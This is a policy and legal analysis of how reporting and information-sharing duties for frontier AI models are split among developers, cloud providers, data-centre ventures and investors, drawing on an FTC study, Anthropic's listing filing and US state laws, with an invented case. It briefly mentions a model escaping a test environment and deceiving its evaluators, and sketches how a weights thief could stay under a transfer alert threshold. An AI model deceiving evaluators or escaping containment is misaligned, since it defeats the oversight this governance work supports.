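# Allocating Reporting and Information-Access Duties among AI Developers, Cloud Providers and Investors

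## The companies in an AI supply chain and what each can see

Reporting and information-access duties are legal obligations to share information about a large AI model. A company may owe this information to a government, the public, its shareholders or the companies it works with. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), by early 2024 China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were all trying to impose reporting requirements on AI companies and the firms that supply their computing power. Lawmakers have to account for how companies now divide the work of building a model. One company designs and trains it, others own the chips and buildings, others provide the money, and each holds only some of the facts that an authority might ask for.

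During training, a program uses a large body of data to adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking the company that trained it. Engineers measure a training run's total computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each typically a single multiplication or addition of two numbers. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second.

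### From the chip to the user

The chain begins with chip suppliers such as Nvidia and AMD, which design or sell AI accelerators, chips specialised for the repetitive arithmetic of AI models. The chips go into a data centre, a building with the power, cooling and network connections to run them in large numbers. The building's owner may do little more than rent it out. *Joint ventures powering the data center build-out*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes a $7 billion venture in which the investment firm Blackstone holds 80% and the data-centre company Digital Realty 20%. Digital Realty, despite its smaller share, manages development and operations for a fee, and so works directly with the equipment.

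A cloud provider rents out computing power that customers use remotely, whether or not the provider owns the building or the chips. The developer trains the AI model or has it trained, and may buy from many suppliers at once. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, named eight suppliers in the filing for its planned stock-market listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda provide capacity, Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic, and AMD has agreed to supply hardware.

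A developer may also hire an evaluation contractor, an outside company that tests the model, often on the contractor's own systems. The contractor might check whether the model will help with a cyberattack or whether it stays within the limits of a task. Some contractors use the same interface as paying customers, while others get deeper access.

The next companies in the chain bring the model to its users. A reseller or host sells access to a model that another company trained. For instance, customers can reach Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Amazon's cloud is also Anthropic's main training partner, as Wealth Professional reported in *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. A host may run the model on its own machines, while a reseller that only forwards requests to the developer sees less. The deploying business builds the model into its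 own product, such as a bank's customer-service assistant, and is closest to the people who use it.

An investor holds shares, convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) or other financial claims on a developer or a data-centre venture, and may never have direct contact with the computing hardware.

These are roles, and one company can fill several. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT and leases Nvidia chips. It has also invested in the cloud provider Lambda, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents computing time back to Nvidia, according to *GPU infrastructure* (2026) by the law firm Clifford Chance. Nvidia is therefore Lambda's supplier, shareholder and customer. One role can also be split between companies. Clifford Chance describes sites where one borrower finances the campus and another finances the chips, so there is no single owner to question about the whole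 data centre.

A company can learn more when it has several roles in the supply chain. Cloud providers that invest in developers can obtain technical and business information that their rivals lack, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US competition agency. But any one employee may know much less than the company's roles would allow it to learn, because the staff who receive a developer's accounts and the staff who monitor the chips it uses may work in different departments and never share information.

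### What there is to report, and the kinds of duty

Compute use is the amount of computing a model consumes. For training, regulators usually measure it as a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), and some rules depend on the speed of the cluster, the group of linked computers used for training. A compute threshold is an amount or speed above which a legal duty applies.

Model access can mean being able to use a model, by sending prompts and getting answers, or being able to reach its weights. The developer can cut off a user at any time, but not someone who has copied the weights.

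A safety incident is an event in which a model, or someone using or attacking it, causes or nearly causes serious harm. Most definitions would include the theft of a model's weights and a model breaking out of a test environment into other companies' systems.

A reporting duty requires a company to tell an authority, the public or investors something. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US developers to report their own largest training runs. It also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report their foreign customers' largest runs. Heim and colleagues distinguish reporting from record keeping, under which a cloud provider may have to store usage data for years but hand it over only when an authority uses a legal power to demand it.

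An information-access duty requires a company to give information to a partner company or obtain it from one. For example, a host might have to forward reports of misuse to the developer, or a developer might have to secure the right to see its cloud provider's logs before it starts training. The duty is meant to get information to the company that can interpret it or has to report it. The authority may never see this information.

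A presumption of access is a rule that treats a company as having, or being able to get, its partner's information unless the company shows otherwise. Ordinarily, an authority that accuses a company of hiding a fact must show that the company knew it, but under this presumption the company must show that it did not know and could not have found out.

### Who sees what

In the table below, "sees" means that the company records the fact in the course of its own work, "estimates" means that it can calculate the figure from its own records, and "told" means that it gets the information only if another company passes it on.

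| Party | Chip-hours and power | Training FLOP | Weights | Test results | User prompts | Incidents | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | Told | Told | Told | Told | Told | Sees chip faults; told the rest | Sees its own sales |
| Data-centre owner | Sees power if it runs the site; told chip-hours | Told | Told | Told | Told | Sees outages and break-ins if it runs the site | Sees rent and building costs |
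| Cloud provider | Sees, on its own machines | Estimates its own part | Stores, does not inspect | Told | Stores if the model runs there, does not inspect | Sees network and hardware events | Sees its own invoices |
| Developer | Sees chip-hours; told power on rented machines | Sees the total | Sees | Sees its own; told the contractor's | Sees on its own service; told elsewhere | Sees on its own systems; told elsewhere | Sees the total |
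| Evaluation contractor | Sees, on its own test machines | Told | Told | Sees its own | Told | Sees during its tests | Sees its own fees |
| Reseller or host | Sees, if it runs the model | Told | Stores, if it runs the model | Told | Sees, so far as its terms allow | Sees misuse on its service | Sees its customers' payments |
| Deploying business | Told | Told | Told | Sees tests of its own product | Sees its own users' | Sees harm to its own users | Sees its own bill |
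| Investor | Told | Told | Told | Told | Told | Told | Sees its own stake; told the rest |

The cloud provider's row has the strongest evidence. Heim and colleagues drew on the privacy policies of six providers, large and small, and on six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Providers already collected customers' identities, the hardware each customer rented and for how long, power consumption and the traffic between machines. Some also measured how busy each chip was. They did not normally inspect a customer's code, data or training settings, and they design their services to prevent them from easily doing so. The other rows are inferences from each company's ordinary work, and a contract can change almost any cell.

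A cloud provider's estimate of the computation used in a training run can be well above the true figure. If a provider rents a customer 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the customer can use at most 8.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can calculate this ceiling from its billing records alone. But chips never run at top speed throughout. If they average 40% of it, the customer gets about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the provider can learn by reading the chips' activity counters. If a fifth of that goes to failed experiments and to serving older models to users, the training run used about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the ceiling, and only the developer can say so with confidence. Power readings are a poor substitute for the counters because a chip's power consumption does not rise in proportion to the work it does.

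A cloud provider can still make a fair guess at what kind of work its customer is doing. Large training runs have a recognisable pattern, with tens of thousands of chips (by 2024 standards) running at a fairly constant rate and exchanging data regularly with each other but little with the outside. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads of ten model designs with 95% accuracy. They caution that such studies mostly used workloads the researchers ran themselves, on few types of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be far too high when each false alarm goes to a regulator. A customer can also disguise its work, though this slows it down. The provider can't tell which data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test unless it looks at the customer's code and data. Chips with a sealed processing area might one day let customers prove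 such facts without revealing anything else, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated the method in commercial use.

Audited accounts record spending, but spending is hard to convert into FLOP. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, of which $2.38 billion went on serving customers. It estimated that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. That estimate covers every model and experiment, and Anthropic manages its computing as one shared pool across all workloads. An investor who reads the filing can learn roughly how much Anthropic spends on research, but cannot use that figure to calculate the size of any one training run.

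Lenders have begun to ask for live monitoring of service levels as well as accounts when a loan depends on a computing service that must perform well every day, according to Clifford Chance. They also negotiate rights to stop funding if performance falls. This is a narrow exception to the "told" entries in the investor's row. A lender with live monitoring knows within hours that a cluster has gone down, but it cannot see the model that was training there.

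### An invented case

In this invented case, developer D trains a model on two clouds, C1 and C2. The data centre that C1 uses belongs to J, a joint venture (a project or company that otherwise separate companies own or run together). Investor I owns 50% of J, D owns 30% and C1 owns 20%. Investor I also holds 15% of D in non-voting shares.

Each piece has a real counterpart. According to A&O Shearman, Meta is a partner, alongside funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, in the joint venture that owns Meta's Hyperion campus, and Meta looks after the property and leases it back. Non-voting stakes in developers are also not unusual. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, describes a class of shares that has no votes except where the law requires them and whose holders are mainly "strategic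 business partners".

The operator of J's building can see how much power C1's machines draw. C1 knows the chip-hours used there, C2 knows the chip-hours used on its own machines, and only D can add the two. Investor I has the most money in the building. If profits follow shares, its interest in J is 54.5%, which is its own 50% plus 15% of D's 30%. It knows the least about the model because it receives only J's accounts and whatever D chooses or has to send its shareholders.

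Suppose a large amount of data leaves the machines that C1 rents to D. C1's network records show the volume, time and destination. A training run normally exchanges little data with outside machines, so an alert engineer might question the transfer. But C1 does not open D's files, so it cannot tell a stolen copy of the weights from a routine backup. D could tell by comparing C1's records with its own, but it has noticed nothing and has no reason to ask for them. D's 30% share of J does not help, because J has power readings, not traffic logs.

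Suppose also that the law requires D to report any theft of weights that it knows of, but requires C1 only to keep records. C1 can then hold the evidence for months without any company breaking a rule or the authority learning of the theft. A reporting duty on C1 would reveal the suspicious traffic, but C1 would also report many ordinary backups. Lawmakers could instead use an information-access duty to give D a right to the records, since only D can interpret them. Or they could leave the records with C1 and presume that D has access to them, which is fair only if D could have obtained them by asking.

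## What partnership contracts let partners learn, and what limits sharing

Whether developer D could get C1's network records by asking depends first on the contract between them. Real contracts of this kind are mostly secret, and the fullest public account comes from an FTC competition inquiry. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to answer questions and hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in January 2025.

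The staff blacked out or anonymised much of what they saw, so many of their findings concern "at least one" unnamed partnership. A right that one cloud provider had may be missing from the other two contracts.

### What the cloud partners could see

The documents described cloud partners having direct access to the specifications of the newest models and to the methods developers used to build, test and deploy them. More than one partnership gave the provider some of the core technology, in some cases with a right to test or sell it. At least one provider had its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work alone.

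At least one partnership also exchanged employees, who could spend most of their time with the other company. One company called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on knowledge of the technology. Knowledge shared this way is hard to trace through reporting rules. If an engineer from C1 sits with D's training team and watches a model fail a safety test, no document passes between the companies, and a confidentiality term may forbid the engineer from telling C1 about the failure.

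One provider could follow its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one knew how many customers used the developer's own service. At least one contract explicitly required the exchange of financial and performance information. Providers also learned how much computing power their partners would need in future, which helped them decide where to build data centres and what to put in them. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball". At least one partnership gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. At least one effectively stopped the developer from releasing a model on its own service before it was available on the provider's cloud, so the provider would have to know about each launch beforehand.

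The FTC staff describe no general right to safety test results or to notice of incidents. This is weak evidence that no such right existed, because the staff were studying competition and the redactions could hide such a right. Still, the rights they do describe are ones a provider would want in order to protect its investment, plan its data centres and improve its own products. A provider with access to a model and permission to test it could run its own safety tests, but it would not learn from them that someone had broken into the developer's network.

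Microsoft could once also hear of such things through its observer seat on OpenAI's board. A board observer usually attends meetings and reads the papers but cannot vote. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, amid antitrust scrutiny. A spokesperson said that Microsoft would continue to receive information, and that regular stakeholder meetings would "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". Unlike a board observer, who hears most of what the directors hear, someone attending a stakeholder meeting hears what the host decides to present.

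Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement several times since 2019. Under the terms they announced in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company and kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. These research rights covered models meant only for OpenAI's internal use. The announcement did not mention incident notices, but it was a summary, and the full contract may contain them.

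### What Anthropic's filing adds

In its stock-market filing of 26 October 2026, Anthropic calls the large cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. When a business buys Claude through Google, Amazon or Microsoft, the cloud company bills the business, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If one of these customers misuses the model, Anthropic may have to ask the cloud company for the name on the account.

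The financial terms also determine some of what partners learn. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a computing-capacity milestone (Mint, *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*). Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, in place of cash rent for chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic updated some of its commitments on 10 November, and *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* (TNOnline) compares the two versions. The exit dates for SpaceXAI come from *Anthropic and SpaceX*, in the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). The last column of the table is an inference from the terms.

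| Partner | Anthropic's commitment | Reported condition | What the partner needs to know to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion to April 2036 | Capacity milestones release financing | How much computing capacity Anthropic has |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion to 2033 | Revenue targets release further financing | Anthropic's revenue |
| Microsoft | $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion to 2033 | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity | Its own billing records |
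| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Either side can give 90 days' notice, from January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another | Nothing further |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Notes pay the quarterly fees on a chip lease | The fees due |

None of these conditions depends on a safety test or an incident. Under the terms in the table, Google has a contractual reason to ask about Anthropic's revenue, but not about whether a model escaped from a test environment.

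Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer, according to Mint. Its day-to-day knowledge of Anthropic must therefore come mainly from its work as a supplier and reseller. Yet Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* estimated that Amazon would own about 14.7% of the company after the listing, and Alphabet, Google's parent, about 13.7%. Amazon's contract limits it to 12%, but Amazon can waive the limit. The prospectus also included plans to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, suppliers that were adding to their stakes, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

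The contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus leave open what security information Anthropic and its cloud providers must share. Rijo lists 33 exhibits, including an investors' rights agreement, five financing agreements with Amazon's cloud business, Broadcom and Google, and a chip lease. The list includes no cloud services agreement, where one would expect clauses on security logs, audits and incident notices. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity units tied to Amazon's. US securities rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors.

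Anthropic's investors' rights agreement may matter less now that the company's shares are listed. The form that US venture investors commonly use gives large shareholders regular accounts and a right to inspect the books until the company lists its shares, though Anthropic's version may differ. Anthropic (2026) announced that the US securities regulator, the SEC, had declared the registration effective on 18 November, and investors could trade the shares the next day.

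Even the existence of a contract can be hard to follow from public filings. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), described an agreement worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 that either side could end on 90 days' notice. In late May 2026, the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreements with Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX justified leaving them out by citing the short notice period. By October, Anthropic's filing showed a price of about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, with no notice allowed before January 2027. Anyone still relying on SpaceX's June prospectus would have had the wrong price and exit date.

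### Legal and technical limits on sharing

Competition law is the most general reason for a willing partner not to share information, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build models that may compete with their partners'. One company in the FTC study worried about cloud partners "cloning" a developer's research.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbid agreements that restrict competition. Companies can break these rules by exchanging sensitive information, even if they never agree on a price, because each can adjust its plans to the other's. US courts generally weigh the harm of an exchange against its benefits. Describing a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) reveals little about a developer's commercial plans and helps others fix the same weakness. Sharing the size and date of the next training run reveals much more about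 those plans. If two developers agree to delay their models, they are jointly limiting supply, and a good purpose may not protect them.

A cloud provider that also develops models can partly solve this problem by setting up a restricted review team, often called a clean team. Its members are a few employees or outside lawyers who have no role in pricing or model development. They see the partner's information and pass on only what others need. In the invented case, C1's security staff could examine D's traffic without telling C1's model builders how much D was training. Such a team is hard to combine with an exchange of engineers who work on both companies' models.

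Sharing only combined figures, another common answer, protects nobody when there are few contributors. Suppose D tells both of its clouds that a training run used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. C1 estimates from its own records that it supplied 3 × 10²⁵, subtracts, and learns that its rival C2 supplied 2 × 10²⁵. US competition agencies once said they would normally not challenge such exchanges if an independent party collected the data, the data were at least three months old, and each figure combined at least five contributors, none with more than a quarter of the total. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023. D could not have met the five-contributor minimum with two clouds, and a three-month delay would make an incident report almost useless.

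D could instead send the details to an independent recipient, such as an auditor. The auditor could compare C1's record of outgoing transfers with D's backup schedule and report only that three transfers matched no backup. C1 would not see the schedule, and D would not see how C1 monitors its network. Both companies would have to trust the auditor's security, since its files would be useful to a thief.

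Directors who sit on two boards raise a related problem. Section 8 of the US Clayton Act generally forbids one person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions where the overlap in business is small. One person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until March 2023. Companies usually have the director resign or leave the room for sensitive subjects. An investor with stakes in two rival developers may appoint different people to each board and forbid them to share what they learn. This protects competition, but an investor that keeps the information separate may be unable to connect related incidents at the two developers.

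Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer can lose that protection if it tells a partner how it trains a model and the partner has no duty to keep the information confidential. Confidentiality agreements greatly reduce this risk, but a vague one can make staff afraid to report a danger. A careful agreement states that it doesn't restrict reports to an authority. If the partner doesn't need the secret, the developer can report directly to the regulator. US freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from release, but a break-in at the agency could still expose them.

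Customer privacy limits what a host can pass on about misuse. Prompts may contain medical records, legal advice or a company's source code. EU data-protection law requires a lawful ground for sharing personal data and limits the data shared to what is necessary for the purpose. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when services open to the public may disclose the contents of customers' communications, and it may cover many prompts. Its exceptions include consent and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. A host can often avoid the problem by sending the developer a description of the attack, the time and an account code, while withholding the customer's name and full conversation until someone shows a legal right to them.

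Encryption creates a different obstacle, because the provider may be unable to read the information. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or on its way between machines. Confidential computing, which uses chips with a sealed processing area, also keeps data encrypted in memory while a program runs. If D holds the keys, C1 can truthfully tell an authority that it cannot read the files it stores for D. C1 can still report chip-hours and network traffic. For the rest, the authority has to ask D or accept a signed statement from the hardware that a particular program ran. That statement does not prove that the program was safe.

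Reporting directly to the regulator avoids several of these obstacles. C1 could send the regulator its traffic records and D could send its backup schedule, without either company seeing the other's. But the regulator would need staff who could compare the two quickly, and D might be the last to hear of the theft, even though only D can change its passwords and shut down its systems.

### Schemes for sharing between companies

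Developers also have an information-sharing agreement of their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed it. The members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers weaknesses that could let someone bypass a model's safeguards, threats from people who attack or misuse models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. This information bears more directly on safety than anything the FTC staff described in the three partnerships. However, the agreement is voluntary, and a data-centre owner such as J would receive nothing through it, even though J's staff might be the first to notice an intruder.

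US law has offered stronger protection for sharing information about cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address an attacker uses or the method by which malicious software gets past a security control. The act protects companies from lawsuits over this sharing if they follow its rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information. It also exempts these exchanges from antitrust law and preserves trade-secret protection for what companies send to the government.

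The act would probably cover C1 telling D about a suspicious destination that C1 had linked to an attack. It would be harder to apply the act to a test in which a model deceived its evaluators, because nobody attacked a computer system. A model that broke out of its test environment into another company's network would fall between these cases, because the addresses and methods it used look much like threat indicators but the training that led to the behaviour does not.

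The act expired at the end of September 2025, and in November Congress revived it only until the end of January 2026. It protects later exchanges only if a further extension covers their date. Companies that want to share information reliably therefore need a contract that works without the act. During a lapse, some exchanges that are now routine may need a lawyer's approval.

### A flow-down clause, term by term

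A flow-down clause is a contract term that passes a legal duty on to a supplier or customer. Suppose the law in the invented case gives D 72 hours to report a theft of weights after learning of it. D needs C1's help to learn of a theft, so it writes a flow-down clause into the cloud contract before training starts.

The **trigger** has to be something C1 can observe without opening D's files, so "Notify us of any theft of weights" would fail. Suppose D's model has a trillion weights and a thief can compress them to half a byte each, for a file of 500 gigabytes. The clause could require C1 to notify D when more than 100 gigabytes leave D's machines within any 30 days for an address that D has not approved. Approving the addresses D uses for backups would prevent most false alarms. A thief who takes 3 gigabytes a day would stay below the limit, at 90 gigabytes every 30 days, and finish in about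 167 days. D could lower the limit, but it would then have more notices to investigate. D should also add a second trigger for unauthorised access to the storage that holds the weights, since a thief might send the file to an approved address.

The notice should give the time, volume and destination of the transfer, the machines involved and the account that ordered it, so that D can check the transfer at once. C1 should also have to preserve the underlying records, which it might otherwise delete on its normal schedule. It does not need to send D anything about other customers or decide whether a theft took place. A clause that required a finished investigation would give C1 a reason to delay the notice.

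The **deadline** has to fit both D's own legal reporting deadline and the event that starts it. If C1 has 24 hours to notify D, and D's 72 hours begin when the notice arrives, the authority may hear nothing for 96 hours after C1's alarm. If the law instead treats D as knowing what C1 knows, D's 72 hours begin with the alarm, and D has only 48 left if the notice arrives at the end of C1's 24 hours. Every extra company adds time. J's operator might discover a break-in and have 12 hours to tell C1, for a total of 108 hours. D can save 24 of those hours by requiring C1's contract with J to have J notify C1 and D at the same time.

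An **audit right** lets D test whether C1 would notice a transfer. D could send a harmless 150-gigabyte file to an unapproved address and see whether a notice arrives within 24 hours. D would need an independent auditor to examine C1's systems more closely, because the same records may concern D's competitors. The auditor could read the full records and give D only those about D's machines. The clause should allow an annual check and another soon after any incident, before staff move on and records disappear.

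The **remedy** is difficult because D may depend on C1. Anthropic, for example, must pay Amazon for at least $110 billion of services and can leave only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint. If such a contract defined one late notice as a material breach, a missed email could release the developer from the whole commitment, and few providers would sign it. With no penalty, the provider could ignore the deadline. A workable clause might cut the minimum payment by a fixed amount for each late notice and allow D to leave after repeated or deliberate failures. Even a right to leave may be of little use, because switching providers is hard. Anthropic said in a filing that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming", as Hindustan Times reported.

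D remains responsible to the authority whatever C1 promises, and the authority usually cannot enforce a contract it did not sign. A small developer that buys computing power on a provider's standard terms may not get such a clause. In other fields, lawmakers have made the clause compulsory. Under EU data-protection law, a company that handles personal data for another must accept audits, pass the same obligations on to its subcontractors and report a data breach to its client without undue delay. The client then generally has 72 hours to notify the authority. Under US defence contracts, subcontractors that suffer certain cyber incidents must report them directly to the Defense Department within 72 hours and give the main contractor the report's reference number. The main contractor then knows that an incident took place, while the details go to the government.

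## Which company reports for a joint venture or shared project

A flow-down clause can help developer D meet its reporting duty, but lawmakers first have to decide which company has that duty. They can choose the company that trained the model, the one that controls the venture, the one that operates the site or the one that puts the product on the market. In a shared project, these may be four different companies.

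US state laws on frontier models, the general-purpose models that take the most computing to train, start with who trains the model. They then use control between companies to decide which developers are big enough for the heavier duties. The EU's AI Act starts with who puts a model on the market. Environmental law often assigns duties to whoever operates a facility, but none of these AI laws gives a company a duty simply because it runs the data centre.

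### Who trained the model

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its duties on the "frontier developer". Counsel Stack's copy of the statute defines this as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for the developer's later changes to the model. "Initiated" should cover a company that hires another to do the training. A cloud provider that only rents out machines probably falls outside the definition. In the invented case, D is therefore the frontier developer, and C1 and C2 are not.

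New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

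The three laws can give different answers when two companies train one model together. Suppose D and C1 each put 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of their own computing into a joint model, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. California's definition also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to reach the threshold, and D and C1 have each used only 60% of that amount. Read literally, the law covers neither company. A court might avoid this result by asking how much computing each partner intended the model to receive in total.

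New York's definition of a developer uses the same words. However, the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines "person" to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". D and C1 are arguably such a group, and the group has used the full 1.2 × 10²⁶. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines "person" the same way but omits the words that tie the amount of computing to the person, so it leaves D and C1 the least room to argue. California's list of definitions does not include "person".

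If the group is the developer, one of its members still has to sign the report. None of the three laws addresses jointly developed models or lets the partners name a lead reporter, meaning one company that reports for the whole project. If D and C1 each assume that the other will report, and neither does, the attorney general will have to determine whom to sue.

New York could settle this by regulation. According to Cooley, its Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the act, including additional reporting requirements, while California's law gives its agency no similar power. California still has some room for interpretation. Deciding which companies the law should cover is one of the choices the state makes as it puts SB 53 into practice, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

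New York's act names only one consortium, Empire AI, and exempts it. Empire AI is a partnership of public and private institutions that does AI research. The act also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities for their academic research. It does not address what happens when a company trains a frontier model with an exempt partner. The company would probably keep its own duties, since the exemption covers the consortium and not everyone who works with it.

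C1 can also report without being a developer, because New York and Illinois must both set up a reporting channel open to the public. Officials must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review the others.

### Who controls the venture

All three state laws define an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same person, whether directly or through other companies. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a rich parent company from avoiding the heavier duties by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales, but it does not give the affiliates themselves a duty to report.

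New York and Illinois require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but only large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. In both states, only large developers also face civil penalties for failing to report an incident, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

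Suppose D had revenue of $300 million last year and J, the data-centre venture, had $250 million. If D controls J, their combined revenue is $550 million and D is a large frontier developer. If D does not control J, only D's $300 million counts. Shareholdings alone don't determine who controls J. If J's decisions need a majority, Investor I's 50% lets it block any proposal but not pass one alone. A shareholder agreement might still give D the power to appoint J's manager and set J's budget, even though D holds only 30%.

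None of the three laws defines "control". US securities rules define an affiliate in almost the same way as these laws, but they also define control, as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, a contract or other means. Under that definition, D might control J with 30%. A court could borrow the definition, though the state laws don't require it to. Accounting standards have their own tests of control, which serve a different purpose.

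An evenly split venture is even harder to classify. Suppose two companies, each with $10 billion in revenue, set up a laboratory with no revenue of its own, and each owns half and can veto its decisions. The laboratory counts as a small developer if neither parent controls it, because the parents are then not its affiliates, but its combined revenue is $20 billion if both do. A regulator could also argue that the parents "initiated" the training and are frontier developers themselves, but it would need evidence of who decided to start the run.

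The original RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, would have avoided this problem because its thresholds were based on training spending. According to Cooley, it covered a developer whose computing costs had passed $5 million for one frontier model and $100 million in total. A laboratory that spent $200 million on one model would have been a large developer no matter who controlled it. New York gave up this advantage when it adopted California's revenue test.

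Investor I's 15% stake in D carries no votes and so gives it no control, but D may still have to list the investor in the ownership statement that New York and Illinois, but not California, require. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The statement must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of a privately held developer, or at least 50% of a publicly traded one. New York requires a new statement every two years and Illinois every year, or sooner if ownership of the model changes.

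Investor I would therefore be on D's list only until D sold shares to the public. The same change affects Anthropic now that it has listed its shares. As a private company, Anthropic would have had to name Amazon or Alphabet if either owned at least 5%. Under the 50% rule, it does not have to name either, because both hold minority stakes.

The statement also covers the developer's owners but not the data centre's, so New York could learn from it that I owns 15% of D, but not that I owns half of J.

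Hochul's memorandum on the original act provided that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an "unaffiliated third party" could describe the limits of its knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The word "unaffiliated" suggests that she expected a developer to know more about changes made by its own affiliates. The amending bill has no such sentence, so D can't rely on this distinction as a rule, though it hints at how officials might read the act.

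### Who operates the site

In data-centre ventures, the majority owner and the operator are often different companies. Ankura's *Joint Ventures as the Operating System of AI Infrastructure* examined more than 100 AI-infrastructure deals from 2021 to 2025 and found that joint ventures had come to make up over half of all strategic partnerships. In these ventures, a capital provider typically holds the majority and the other partner handles delivery. At the Hyperion campus, Blue Owl's funds hold 80% and Meta, which manages the property, holds 20%. Blue Owl's funds would therefore report for Hyperion if the law assigned the duty to the majority owner, whereas Meta would report if the law assigned it to the operator.

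Even an 80% stake may not give a company control of a joint venture. Ankura warns that ventures can deadlock when their agreements require unanimous consent for strategy, budgets or financing. According to A&O Shearman, some hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) also share approval rights over land, power and campus design with the data-centre builder. To apply a control test, a regulator would have to read these agreements, which are rarely public.

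It is much easier to find out who runs a site. The operator's staff are also there when someone breaks in or the cooling fails, and they can report it without convening the board. But a data centre may have more than one operator. In the invented case, one company runs J's building and C1 runs the machines inside it. The building's operator would notice an intruder at the door, and C1 would notice one on the network. Neither would know that D's model had deceived its evaluators. An operator test is therefore useful for physical and network events but a poor way to decide which company should report on a model's behaviour.

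### Who places the product on the market

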